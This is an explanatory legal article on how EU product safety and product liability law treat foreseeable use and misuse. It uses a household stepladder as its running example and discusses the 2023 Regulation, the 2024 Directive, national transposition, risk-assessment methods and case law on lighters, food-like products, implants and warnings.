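# Foreseeable use and misuse in EU product safety and product liability law

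## Two branches of law that ask how a product will be used

European Union law deals with dangerous consumer goods through two separate branches. Product safety law forbids businesses to sell unsafe products, and public authorities enforce it, if possible before anyone gets hurt. Product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, which lawyers call strict liability. Under both branches, whether a product counts as unsafe or defective depends partly on how people will use it, including some uses the manufacturer did not intend.

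A manufacturer designs a household stepladder for changing light bulbs and reaching high cupboards, and puts a label on the side warning users not to stand on the top step. Users often ignore the warning when a cupboard is slightly too high.

### Before the fall and after it

If the ladder tips over more easily than it should, safety law applies even before anyone falls. Its central rule, the general safety requirement, is that only safe consumer products may be placed or made available on the EU market. Every member state has market surveillance authorities, public bodies that check goods on sale. They can take a dangerous ladder off the shelves, order a recall and alert their counterparts abroad through Safety Gate (formerly RAPEX), an EU-wide warning system. The safety statute now in force, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), also gives the buyer of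 a recalled ladder a right to a remedy, but that remedy does not cover injuries such as a broken wrist.

To be compensated for her wrist injury, the user needs a civil claim. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the newer of the two liability statutes, she must prove that the ladder was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A ladder is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer is liable for a defective ladder even if it tested every batch. But if the ladder was not defective, she gets nothing under the Directive, however serious her injury.

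She may still sue for negligence or breach of contract under national law, because the Directive does not affect those claims. A contract clause cannot take away her claim under the Directive. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable.

A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the German reform, describes safety law as preventive and liability law as the law of compensation when damage happens anyway. It also identifies a rule that connects the two in court. If a claimant shows that the ladder broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered, the court presumes that the ladder was defective, and the manufacturer has to disprove it.

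### Four instruments

The EU passed a directive on compensation for defective products in 1985 and legislated on general product safety later. The 2001 version of the safety directive lasted into the 2020s, when the EU replaced both laws within a year and a half of each other.

| Instrument | Branch | Adopted | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 85/374/EEC | Liability | 25 July 1985 | Products placed on the market or put into service before 9 December 2026 |
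| Directive 2001/95/EC | Safety | 3 December 2001 | Until the Regulation took over on 13 December 2024 |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/988 | Safety | 10 May 2023 | Since 13 December 2024 |
| Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | Liability | 23 October 2024 | Products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |

Three of the four are directives, and the fourth is a regulation. Each member state has to write a directive's content into national law, a step called transposition, so a ladder manufacturer answers under the German or Austrian statute. A regulation applies to the manufacturer directly. The EU legislature chose a regulation for product safety because, according to the Regulation's third recital, its rules "leave no scope for divergent transposition by Member States".

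An EU regulation binds sellers even when a national parliament is slow to act, as happened in Germany. The country still needed a national act to carry out the safety Regulation. According to the law firm Hengeler Mueller's *Das neue Produktsicherheitsgesetz*, a first attempt failed when the parliamentary term ended early, and the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved a second bill only on 18 December 2025. By then the Regulation had bound every ladder seller in Germany for a year.

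The EU kept using a directive for liability, but Article 3 of the 2024 Directive bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, except where it allows them to. The Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and member states then had two years to transpose it.

Each instrument is also divided into articles and recitals. The articles contain the binding rules. The recitals, which are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, explain the legislature's aims. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no rules of their own. For instance, Article 7 of the 2024 Directive lists "reasonably foreseeable use of the product" among the circumstances a court must consider when assessing a defect. By contrast, recital 9 of the Regulation only explains that products designed exclusively for professionals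 should come under the Regulation once they have migrated to the consumer market, since they can endanger consumers under reasonably foreseeable conditions. A tall trade ladder that ends up in a DIY store is one example.

### Misuse that a manufacturer should expect

Article 4 of the 2024 Directive defines eighteen terms, but none of them concerns use, and the word "misuse" does not appear in any of the Directive's articles. This section therefore needs to define the basic terms.

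Intended use is the use for which the manufacturer designed and presented the product. For the stepladder, that means opening the legs fully on a level floor and climbing to one of the lower steps to reach something. Misuse is any use that departs from the intended use or from the instructions. Reasonably foreseeable use is any use the manufacturer should expect in practice, intended or not.

An act can be both misuse and foreseeable, although people tend to treat the two as opposites. Whether it is misuse depends on the product's design and instructions, while whether it is foreseeable depends on what people actually do. Standing on the top step of a ladder is both, because the label warns against it and people do it anyway. The warning even counts a little against the manufacturer on foreseeability, because it is hard to call an act unforeseeable after printing a warning against it.

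Someone who lays the folded ladder against the back of a van and rides a motorcycle up it has also misused it, but few people would say that a maker of household stepladders should have designed for motorcycles. Courts applying liability law exclude such unreasonable misuse when they judge how safe the product had to be. Many cases between the top step and the motorcycle are arguable. A user might lean the folded ladder against a wall, or stand it on a table to reach a stairwell light, and a toddler might climb it because a parent left it open in the hall.

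A foreseeable misuse belongs in the assessment, but the manufacturer is not liable for every accident that follows from it. The ladder may still pass, and if it does not, the Directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation where the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Under recital 22 of the Regulation, safety should come primarily from a product's design and features, taking into account its "intended and foreseeable use", with warnings and instructions for the risks that remain. A manufacturer who knows that people stand on the top step should therefore consider widening the base before relying on a warning label.

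### Which liability rules govern which ladder

For some years the old and new liability rules will both apply, and which one covers a ladder depends on when it reached the market. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that the 2024 Directive as first published applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An official correction (corrigendum) of 7 May 2026 changed this to after 8 December.

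The uncorrected text left a one-day gap. Article 21, the repeal clause, keeps the 1985 Directive in place for products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. The original wording applied the new Directive only to products placed on the market after that date, so neither Directive would have covered a ladder placed on the market on 9 December itself.

The day of the purchase is irrelevant, and so is the day of the accident. "Placing on the market" means the first time anyone supplies the product for distribution, consumption or use on the EU market in the course of business. Say a manufacturer delivers a ladder to a wholesaler in November 2026, a customer buys it in March 2027, and she falls from it in 2029. The 1985 rules govern her claim. If the wholesaler's next delivery arrived on 10 December 2026, the ladder beside hers on the shop shelf, identical down to the label, comes under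 the 2024 rules. (This assumes that each ladder counts separately and not the model as a whole, which is the usual reading in EU product law.)

Article 21 sets no date on which the 1985 Directive stops governing older products, but in practice the time limit on claims does. Under both Directives, the right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, unless the injured person has started proceedings by then. For a ladder placed on the market on the last day of the old regime, the 1985 Directive would therefore matter until December 2036, and after that only for lawsuits still pending. The 2024 Directive allows 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but the 1985 Directive has no equivalent provision.

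### Transposition by early December 2026

The member states had until 9 December 2026 to bring their new liability laws into force, and many were on course to miss the deadline. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith counted three that had finished. Hungary's parliament acted in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. Twelve more states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and the firm found no public movement in the other five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain).

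Germany has since transposed the directive too. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), is Bundestag paper 21/4297, dated 25 February. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), on the Bundestag's website, announced the final vote for 8 October. The bill passed that day and appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software developer's guide to the new rules. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), a report on the German technology site ifun.de, also gives October for the Bundestag's vote and 9 December as the date the new rules start to apply. At least four states have now transposed the directive, and the number may be higher because Reed Smith had expected Slovakia and the Netherlands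 to follow in the autumn.

Austria's justice ministry sent its draft of a new Product Liability Act to parliament only on 23 October, and the public consultation closed on 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky could find neither a government bill nor a vote. Until parliament acts, the Austrian *Produkthaftungsgesetz* (1988) remains in force, even for ladders that the 1985 Directive no longer covers. The draft would apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If parliament passes it late and keeps that date, the new act will apply retroactively to products placed on the market since then, but this is not yet certain.

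The national laws and drafts also differ from one another, despite the ban on divergence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025; updated August 2026) identifies differences in compensation for pain and suffering, disclosure of evidence, and the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Reed Smith lists much the same differences. Neither source reports a state that changes the rule on foreseeable use, so on that point the national laws should at least start from the same text.

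If a member state misses the Directive's deadline, the European Commission can bring infringement proceedings against it. These begin with a letter of formal notice. When the Commission sent a batch of these letters over other directives in September 2026, governments had two months to respond, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The proceedings do not compensate an injured person, such as someone who falls off a ladder in Vienna. Nor can that person simply invoke the Directive, which, as Freeman and colleagues note, does not apply directly in the member states.

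In 1994, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what happens when a member state fails to transpose a directive into national law. Paola Faccini Dori had signed a contract for a language course at Milan's central railway station, then changed her mind. An EU directive gave consumers a right to cancel such contracts, but Italy had not transposed it. The Court held that she could not rely on the directive against a private company, but that Italian courts had to interpret Italian law in line with it as far as they could. If that was not enough, Italy had to compensate her, provided that the directive was meant to give individuals rights, that its text made clear what those rights were, and that Italy's failure had caused her loss.

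A claimant in Vienna would therefore have to rely on the 1988 act, which a court must interpret in line with the 2024 Directive as far as the act's wording allows. That may be enough on many points, but not on all of them. For example, the old rules exclude the first 500 euros of property damage, a threshold the Directive abolishes. If a defective ladder from the gap period falls over and breaks 400 euros' worth of crockery, a court probably cannot use interpretation to remove a figure written into the statute. The owner would have to claim the 400 euros from the Republic of Austria in a second, more difficult lawsuit, which hardly anyone would bring for so small a sum.

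## Foreseeable conditions of use in product safety law

Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2023/988 contains the general safety requirement. Article 3(2) defines "safe product", and most of the definition's wording comes from Article 2(b) of the 2001 Directive.

| Part of the definition | 2001 Directive, Article 2(b) | 2023 Regulation, Article 3(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use" | Same wording |
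| Time | "including duration" | "including the actual duration of use" |
| Set-up and upkeep | Putting into service, installation and maintenance, where applicable | Not in the definition; Article 6(1)(a) covers the instructions for them |
| Permitted risk | None, or the minimum compatible with the product's use | Same |
| Protection | High level for "persons" | High level for "consumers" |
| Aspects to consider | Four, inside the definition | Eight, in Article 6 |

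The word "actual" is new, and it suggests that authorities should look at how long people really keep a ladder, even if the manufacturer has printed a replacement date on it. Age alone can make a product dangerous. The guidelines for national authorities on assessing risks, annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2018), give the example of an electric blanket, whose thin cords become fragile after ten years even if the blanket has never been used.

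The change from "persons" to "consumers" is harder to assess. The Regulation defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession, so a literal reading would exclude a postal worker hit by a ladder on her round. The 2018 guidelines counted bystanders as consumers, giving the example of someone hit in the eye by a splinter from a chain saw, and it would be surprising if the legislature had meant to protect fewer bystanders.

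### Misuse without the word

Articles 3 and 6 do not contain the word "misuse", but the Commission's 2021 proposal, as the Council of the European Union circulated it, required products to be safe under reasonably foreseeable conditions of "use or misuse". In January 2022 France, then holding the Council's presidency, proposed a recital to explain the idea. Under the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise proposal on Block 1* (2022), businesses would have had to consider any reasonably foreseeable misuse except "reckless, malevolent or criminal behaviour". They could have sold a product that people foreseeably misuse if it came with safeguards such as warnings. The revised draft of February, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise proposal* (2022), kept both points.

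The adopted Regulation contains neither the words "or misuse" nor the recital. The words were probably omitted because they were redundant, not to let manufacturers ignore misuse, since foreseeable conditions of use already include foreseeable misuse.

The missing exception for reckless behaviour matters more. Standing on the top step of a ladder despite a printed warning is arguably reckless, so under the French draft a manufacturer could have argued that the exception covered it. Under the adopted text, the manufacturer has to argue that this use was not reasonably foreseeable, which is much harder.

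Several provisions cover uses that the manufacturer did not intend. Article 3(1) applies the Regulation to any item that consumers are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions, even if the manufacturer meant it for someone else, as with the trade ladder in the DIY store. The 2021 proposal would have included anything consumers "can" use under such conditions, which is a broader test because consumers can use almost anything.

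Article 6(1)(e) requires an assessment of who uses the product, especially children, older people and people with disabilities, who may not notice a danger in time. According to the 2018 guidelines, a child who touches a hot surface feels the heat only after about eight seconds, by which time the skin has burnt. An ordinary adult can also become vulnerable, for instance if the warnings are in a language she does not understand. But it is not enough to consider only the most vulnerable users, because the risk to everyone else may be higher if vulnerable users rarely come near the product.

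Article 6(1)(f) covers products whose appearance is likely to lead people to use them in a way the designer did not intend. It mentions products that people could mistake for food, and those that children are likely to use or that resemble things made for children. If a manufacturer shapes a stepladder like a giraffe, it has to expect children to climb it, even if the label says the ladder is for adults. Points (b) and (c) also cover foreseeable combinations of products. If people commonly hang a heavy tool tray on the ladder, the manufacturer has to consider whether the ladder will tip.

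### Design before warnings

Recital 22 puts design ahead of warnings. This order makes practical sense because, according to the 2018 guidelines, people use products for other purposes even when the instructions are clear. A warning may make an accident less likely because careful users heed it, but it does not help a toddler who cannot read.

This order appears only in the recital, however. Article 6 lists design and warnings among the aspects to consider without ranking them. An authority therefore could not ban a ladder merely because the manufacturer added a label when it could have widened the base. It would have to show that the ladder is unsafe even with the label, and evidence that users ignore the label would help. (Whether a warning protects the manufacturer against compensation claims is a question for liability law.)

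Article 9 requires the manufacturer to carry out an internal risk analysis before it places the product on the market, and to prepare technical documentation. This must at least describe the product in general terms and cover the features that affect its safety. Where appropriate given the possible risks, the documentation must also include an analysis of those risks and explain how the manufacturer eliminated or reduced them. A sensible file for a stepladder would cover people standing on the top step and include the results of a tipping test. The manufacturer must keep the file up to date and available to the authorities for ten years.

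The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), written for businesses, state that the manufacturer should take account of the precautionary principle in this analysis. Under this principle, the manufacturer takes precautions when there is reason to doubt that a product is safe, without waiting for proof of harm.

A use can become foreseeable after the product is sold. Manufacturers must give consumers a way to report accidents, investigate safety complaints and keep a register of them. If thirty customers report laying a ladder flat between two trestles and walking along it, the manufacturer can hardly call a later accident from that use unforeseeable. Once the manufacturer has reason to believe that the ladder is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem, if necessary by a recall, and inform consumers and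 the authorities.

### Risks that the law accepts

A safe product can still injure people, because the definition allows the minimum risk compatible with the product's use, as long as that risk is acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. For example, people can fall off any ladder, and a knife has to be sharp. The 2018 guidelines list knives, scissors and chain saws among the products whose dangers people know or easily recognise, and can therefore guard against by taking care or wearing protective equipment.

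This applies only to visible dangers. If a knife's blade comes loose from the handle during normal use, it is no defence that everyone knows knives are sharp. The acceptable minimum risk also varies by product, and is probably much lower for a toy than for a chain saw.

Article 6(2) also bars authorities from treating a product as dangerous merely because a higher level of safety is feasible or safer products are available. A stepladder does not become dangerous because a competitor brings out one with a wider base. The comparison may still be useful as evidence, because where no presumption of safety applies, Article 8 requires an assessment to consider the state of the art and the safety consumers can reasonably expect.

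A product is presumed safe if it meets the relevant European standards, but only for the risks those standards cover. Authorities may still act if there is evidence that the product is dangerous.

### Lighters in the hands of children

Manufacturers make cigarette lighters for adults, but small children play with them. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 11 May 2006* (2006) required member states to allow only child-resistant lighters on the market and to ban novelty lighters. An existing standard for lighters gave a presumption of safety, but it did not cover this risk because it had no specifications on child resistance.

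The Commission cited a 1997 British government report, which estimated about 1,200 fires, 260 injuries and 20 deaths a year in the EU. These figures were nine years old when the Commission cited them, and the report's title refers to children under five playing with lighters and matches, so lighters alone may have caused fewer. The American evidence is stronger because it includes the effect of a design rule. In 1993 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that children using lighters caused more than 5,000 fires, 1,150 injuries and 170 deaths a year. The United States introduced a child-resistance requirement in 1994, and a 2002 study reported that fires, injuries and deaths had fallen by 60%.

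The Commission reasoned that lighters are inherently hazardous and very numerous, and that children can be expected to play with them. It concluded that it had to deal with the risk lighters pose "in relation to their possible use in play by children". It required manufacturers to change the design, even though a parent who leaves a lighter within reach may be careless.

Under the decision, a lighter is child-resistant if children younger than 51 months cannot operate it under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions, so a six-year-old may still be able to light it. The manufacturer might achieve child resistance by making the lighter harder to press or by requiring a complicated sequence of movements.

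More expensive lighters could be exempt from this requirement if they were refillable, repairable, built to last at least five years and covered by a two-year guarantee. The Commission relied on a 1987 American study that attributed 96% of accidents caused by children playing with lighters to disposable ones, and observed that people are likely to pay more attention to a valuable lighter. On this reasoning, how foreseeable the misuse is depends partly on how adults treat the product.

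The ban on novelty lighters had no such exemption. It covered, for example, lighters that play music or look like toys, cartoon characters or food. The decision described them as resembling objects "commonly recognised as appealing to or intended for use by children", and Article 6(1)(f) of the Regulation now uses the same words for consumer products in general.

The 2006 decision was temporary, but the European Commission later extended it, for example through its *Commission Implementing Decision of 5 February 2014* (2014). According to EU Monitor's *Decision 2007/231*, a 2007 amendment to the 2006 decision ceased to have effect on 11 May 2017. The general safety requirement still applies to lighters.

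### Products that look like food

A separate EU law, Directive 87/357/EEC, covered products that resemble food until the Regulation replaced it in December 2024. The main case on the Directive, *Get Fresh Cosmetics* (C-122/21), concerned bath bombs that looked like food. The manufacturer and the Lithuanian consumer protection authority disagreed about how much evidence of danger the authority needed.

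The Court of Justice ruled in June 2022 that the authority did not have to demonstrate "by objective and substantiated data" that putting such a product in the mouth could lead to risks such as choking or poisoning. This makes sense for a preventive law, because authorities that needed accident statistics would have to wait for enough children to be harmed before acting.

The authority still has to assess each product individually and justify its decision. If a bath bomb looks like a cupcake, the authority should explain why someone, especially a child, is likely to mistake it for food and put it in their mouth, and how this could hurt them. Pointing out the resemblance is not enough. The reasons would differ between a bath bomb the size of a grapefruit and a strawberry-shaped eraser that fits in a toddler's throat.

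Under Recital 104 of the Regulation, authorities should take this ruling into account. But the recital also provides that food-like products should count as dangerous "following risk assessment". It is not entirely clear how to reconcile the two, because a risk assessment normally involves estimating probabilities. Presumably an authority may rely on reasoned estimates where it has no measurements. The Commission's method for calculating risk depends heavily on such estimates.

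### Calculating the risk of an accident

Under the 2018 guidelines, assessors break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. One example in the guidelines is a plastic socket protector, which parents use to stop small children from poking metal objects into the socket. Its holes are so narrow that a plug can get stuck, and the parent may pull the protector out together with the plug.

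| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| The protector comes out with the plug | 9/10 |
| The parent does not notice | 1/10 |
| A child plays with a thin metal object | 1/10 |
| Nobody is watching the child | 1/2 |
| The child puts the object into the socket | 3/10 |
| The object reaches a live part | 1/2 |
| The shock is fatal, with no circuit breaker to stop it | 1/4 |

Multiplying these gives 27/160,000, or about 1 in 5,900 over the life of the product. The guidelines grade injuries from 1 (first aid is enough) to 4 (death or severe disability), so electrocution is a 4. For injuries at that level, a probability above 1 in 10,000 makes the risk serious, the highest category, so this protector presents a serious risk. The risk would be high between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, medium between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and low below that.

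The guidelines also calculate the risk of a socket with no protector as 3/80,000, or about 1 in 27,000, which is only a high risk. A fatal accident is 4.5 times as likely with the faulty protector, mainly because the guidelines assume that a child playing with a metal object is unattended in 1 case out of 2 when the parents believe that the socket is protected, compared with 1 in 100 when it has no protector.

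Nobody has measured most of these probabilities, and the result is sensitive to them. If the child were unattended a quarter of the time instead of half, the probability would fall to about 1 in 11,900 and the risk level would drop from serious to high. In such borderline cases, the guidelines suggest that the assessor may want to choose the higher risk level. *Safety Gate*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), calls product risk assessment "a subjective process" despite the guidelines.

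Since 13 December 2024 authorities have had to apply the criteria in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024). It keeps the method and grid of risk levels from the 2018 decision, which it does not expressly repeal. One difference is that a scenario may now have no more than five steps, because each additional step can reduce the probability considerably. An authority assessing the socket protector would therefore have to merge some of the seven steps. It could, for instance, treat "the protector comes out and the parent does not notice" as a single step with a probability of 9/100, which leaves the final result unchanged.

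For some products, authorities can now presume a serious risk without calculating it. These include toys for children under three with small parts that come off, and clothes for young children with drawstrings at the neck. The presumption also applies if a product is likely to cause severe injuries and users cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves.

The risk level mainly determines how urgently authorities must act. They must report measures against serious risks through Safety Gate, while reporting measures against lesser risks is optional. A product can be dangerous, and therefore illegal to sell, without presenting a serious risk.

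### Rare but severe misuse

The 2018 guidelines let assessors include even "totally unperceived" misuse scenarios in the calculation, because their very low probability keeps them from influencing the result too much. Riding a motorcycle up a folded ladder could be fatal, but if this happens with fewer than one ladder in a million, the risk is low.

Legally, a product is dangerous only if it is unsafe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. An authority could calculate the risk of a motorcycle accident involving a ladder, but it could hardly ban the ladder because of that risk.

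A rare but foreseeable accident is different. The guidelines give the example of a fastening on a drinks container that could come loose and choke a child. Such a death may be extremely unlikely, but a simple change to the lid could eliminate the risk, so action may be justified. If the risk is extremely small, the authority may let the seller clear its existing stock.

The grid measures the risk from a single product over its lifetime, but under the guidelines, authorities should also consider how many people are exposed when they decide what to do. A small risk per lighter can still kill children every year when many lighters are sold. With 20 deaths a year, the risk of a fatal accident per lighter is below 1 in a million if more than 20 million are sold annually, and EU sales were surely far higher. This would be a low risk on the grid, yet the Commission called the risk from lighters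 serious in 2006.

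## Misuse and the definition of a defective product

Liability law has used much the same test for a defective product since 1985. Under Article 6 of the older Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, taking all circumstances into account. The article lists three of these circumstances: how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when the manufacturer put it into circulation.

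Article 6 of the 1985 Product Liability Directive does not mention misuse, but under the sixth recital, safety is assessed "by excluding any misuse of the product not reasonable under the circumstances". This excludes unreasonable misuse, such as putting a motorcycle on a stepladder, and implies that courts should still consider reasonable misuse.

Article 7 of the 2024 Directive lists nine circumstances, whereas the 1985 Directive listed three. The legislature kept the rule on misuse close to the 1985 one, although the Commission had proposed something different.

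| | 1985 Directive | Commission proposal, 2022 | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety that counts | What "a person" is entitled to expect | What "the public at large" is entitled to expect | What "a person" is entitled to expect, or what the law requires |
| Use, in the article | Use that one could reasonably expect | "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse" | "reasonably foreseeable use" |
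| Misuse, in the recitals | Out if "not reasonable under the circumstances" | Not mentioned | In if "not unreasonable under the circumstances" |

### From the article back to the recitals

The Commission's proposed wording, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), would have put misuse into an article of the liability rules for the first time. It would have covered any reasonably foreseeable misuse, without also requiring the misuse to be reasonable.

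In its negotiating position of June 2023, the Council of the European Union added a recital under which foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable. Parliament's position had no equivalent recital. A Council table from December 2023 comparing the two positions lists the Council's recital as the compromise, with a margin comment describing it as "clarifying some elements" of the article on defects. With small changes, it became recital 31 of the final text, the Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

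The comment does not explain why the words "and misuse" were removed from the article. They may have seemed redundant once a recital explained that "use" includes some misuse. A similar change was made during the drafting of the safety Regulation.

This probably does not change the law. The 1985 recital excludes misuse that is not reasonable, and the 2024 recital includes misuse that is not unreasonable. The two tests differ only if some behaviour is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Standing on the top step of a ladder might be an example, since many people would call it silly but few would call it outrageous. A court that accepted this middle category would treat slightly more misuse as covered under the new text than under the old.

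The German government's bill lists only foreseeable use. In the explanatory memorandum, the government adds that this includes misuse that is not unreasonable, citing recital 31 and repeating its examples. It does not present this as a change.

The new recital gives two examples, a machine operator who loses concentration and the foreseeable behaviour of groups such as children. The operator may well be careless, and a toddler does not reason about risks at all. The recital treats neither as unreasonable, so "unreasonable" must mean something stronger than "careless".

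### Foreseeable but unreasonable

To expect something can mean either to predict it or to be entitled to it. A solvent manufacturer can predict that some teenagers will inhale the vapour to get high, but that alone does not entitle the public to a solvent that is safe to inhale.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case of this kind in 1981, after a young person had inhaled vapours for their intoxicating effect. It held that the manufacturer did not have to warn against this, because using the product as a drug was unrelated to its purpose. The court applied fault-based national law, as the Directive did not yet exist, but the result would probably be the same under recital 31. Under the Commission's 2022 wording, the claimant could have argued that sniffing was a foreseeable misuse, but the court would still have had to decide what safety the public was entitled to expect.

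Misuse is relevant to whether a product is defective only if it is both foreseeable and not unreasonable. Misuse that is reasonable but unforeseeable is rarer than the opposite. For example, someone who pushes a household stepladder across thin ice to reach a drowning child is behaving reasonably, but the manufacturer could hardly have foreseen it. This use does not count, because recital 31 includes misuse only as part of foreseeable use.

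Recital 46 explains the term "reasonably foreseeable use" for a rule about proving defects. In that rule, the term covers the use described in the manufacturer's information, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

The word "lawful" is awkward because some unlawful uses, such as driving 10 km/h over the speed limit, are extremely predictable. On a literal reading, a tyre that bursts at 140 km/h could count as safe in a country with a limit of 130 km/h. A court is very unlikely to accept this, since drivers are surely entitled to expect more from a tyre. The word makes more sense as a way to exclude plainly criminal uses, such as a burglar's use of the stepladder. Recital 46 also may not govern the definition of a defect.

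The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on where reasonable misuse ends. Its best-known judgments on the meaning of defect in the 1985 Directive concerned heart implants, a vaccine and a newspaper's health tip, and misuse was not the issue in any of them. National courts have therefore had to draw the line themselves. Differences between their rulings should become easier to spot, because recitals 60 and 61 of the 2024 Directive say that member states should publish final judgments from their higher courts and that the Commission should collect them in a public database.

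### What the public is entitled to expect

The negotiators also disagreed about whose expectations should count. The Commission and the Council wanted to refer to the public at large, while Parliament preferred "an average person". The adopted article uses the 1985 wording, "a person", but under recital 30 this means the public at large and not any particular person.

When the court decides whether the ladder was defective, it therefore does not matter whether the claimant personally believed the top step was safe or, as a roofer, knew better. Her knowledge may matter later, when the court considers her own fault.

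Much of recital 30 comes from *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13 and C-504/13), which the Court of Justice decided in March 2015. A manufacturer had discovered that a seal in some of its pacemakers could deteriorate and cause the battery to run out early, and that a switch in some of its defibrillators could stick. Surgeons replaced the devices, and German health insurers sued for costs connected with the operations. Nobody had established that the devices removed from these patients were faulty.

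The Court held that an implant on which a patient's life depends can be defective merely because it belongs to a series with a potential defect. The safety that the public is entitled to expect depends on a product's purpose, its objective characteristics and the needs of the people it is meant for, and patients who depend on such implants are entitled to expect an especially high level of safety.

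The patients in *Boston Scientific* had not misused anything, and the judgment does not settle how much misuse a manufacturer must allow for. Its list mentions the intended purpose but not foreseeable use. Parliament wanted to replace the intended purpose with foreseeable use in the recital, but the final version contains both. This makes it harder to argue from the judgment that only the intended use matters.

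Article 7 lists the needs of the intended users as a separate item. That item would not help a toddler injured by an office machine, because the machine is not intended for toddlers. The child would have to rely on foreseeable use and on recital 31, which mentions children.

A product may be safe enough even if its manufacturer should have foreseen a child's behaviour. In *Pollard v Tesco* (2006), a thirteen-month-old boy swallowed dishwasher powder from a bottle with a child-resistant cap. The cap took less force to unscrew than a British Standard required. The English Court of Appeal still held that the product was not defective, because the cap was harder to open than an ordinary one. Shoppers could expect no more than that, since they do not know what force the standard prescribes.

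In *Bogle v McDonald's* (2002), the High Court in London rejected the claims of 36 people, many of them small children, who were scalded by hot drinks. The court reasoned that people know coffee is hot and can burn them if it spills, but still want to buy it hot. It found that they expect the restaurant to take precautions, but not ones that would stop it from serving hot drinks in cups with removable lids.

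Both courts applied the British statute that transposed the 1985 Directive, although the claimants in *Bogle* also alleged negligence. *Bogle* would probably be decided the same way under the 2024 Directive. *Pollard* might be decided differently if a mandatory rule had set the force needed to open the cap, because a product that lacks legally required safety is now defective regardless of what shoppers know. A voluntary standard would not have this effect by itself.

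### Why a warning does not cure a defect

Under recital 31, a warning is not enough to make "an otherwise defective product safe", because defectiveness depends on the safety the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If a warning were enough, a manufacturer could lower the required level of safety by adding warnings to the label.

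Warnings still matter, because Article 7 lists labelling and instructions among the circumstances to consider. The word "otherwise" in the recital is important because some products are defective only for lack of a warning, and an adequate warning solves the problem. A strong glue, for example, may be acceptable if the tube carries a warning to open a window. But a label does not stop a ladder from tipping over if its base is too narrow.

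Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2009, in a case about airbags that went off without a collision (VI ZR 107/08). A manufacturer must first try to remove a danger through design. If this is impossible or cannot reasonably be expected, and the product may be sold despite the danger, the manufacturer must warn users about the risks of intended use and of obvious misuse. The court also held that the safety expectations under the German Product Liability Act follow the same objective standards as a manufacturer's duties under fault-based law. Older German judgments on misuse are therefore relevant to the Directive's test, even where they rest on fault, although they cannot settle what the Directive means.

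The most instructive of these is a 1991 judgment on sweetened baby tea. Parents had let their child suck the tea from a bottle for long periods, as a comforter, and the sugar ruined the child's teeth. Applying fault-based law, the Federal Court of Justice held that the manufacturer should have expected this use and clearly warned parents about the damage. A notice that parents could easily overlook among the other text on the packaging was not enough. Parents commonly use a bottle to calm a child, and few would have known how much harm this could cause.

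In 1999 the same court dealt with a paper shredder that had injured a small child's fingers (VI ZR 192/98). It considered a warning necessary because users could not readily tell that small fingers could reach the blades through the slot. The judgment concerns the manufacturer's duty to warn. German strict liability did not cover pain and suffering until 2002, so a child injured in this way had to rely on fault-based law for that part of the claim. A court applying recital 31 today might go further. Toddlers cannot read warnings, so the court would have to consider whether the public is entitled to expect a narrower slot or a guard, even if the label is good.

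A manufacturer might also try to limit its liability by defining the product's purpose narrowly, for example by selling a stepladder "for changing light bulbs only". Clemens Danda discusses this problem in the opening chapter of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025), a German volume on the new Directive. Some EU laws allow this. Danda's example is the regulation on electronic identification, under which providers can avoid liability by clearly telling users about restrictions on use. Danda sees a tension between this rule and Article 7, which covers foreseeable use as well as the stated purpose. Ladders have no such special rule, so the light-bulb label should have no more effect than any other warning.

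### When the injured person is also at fault

Article 13(2) lets a court reduce or refuse compensation because of the user's own fault, but only after it has found a defect. The 1985 Directive had essentially the same rule in Article 8(2).

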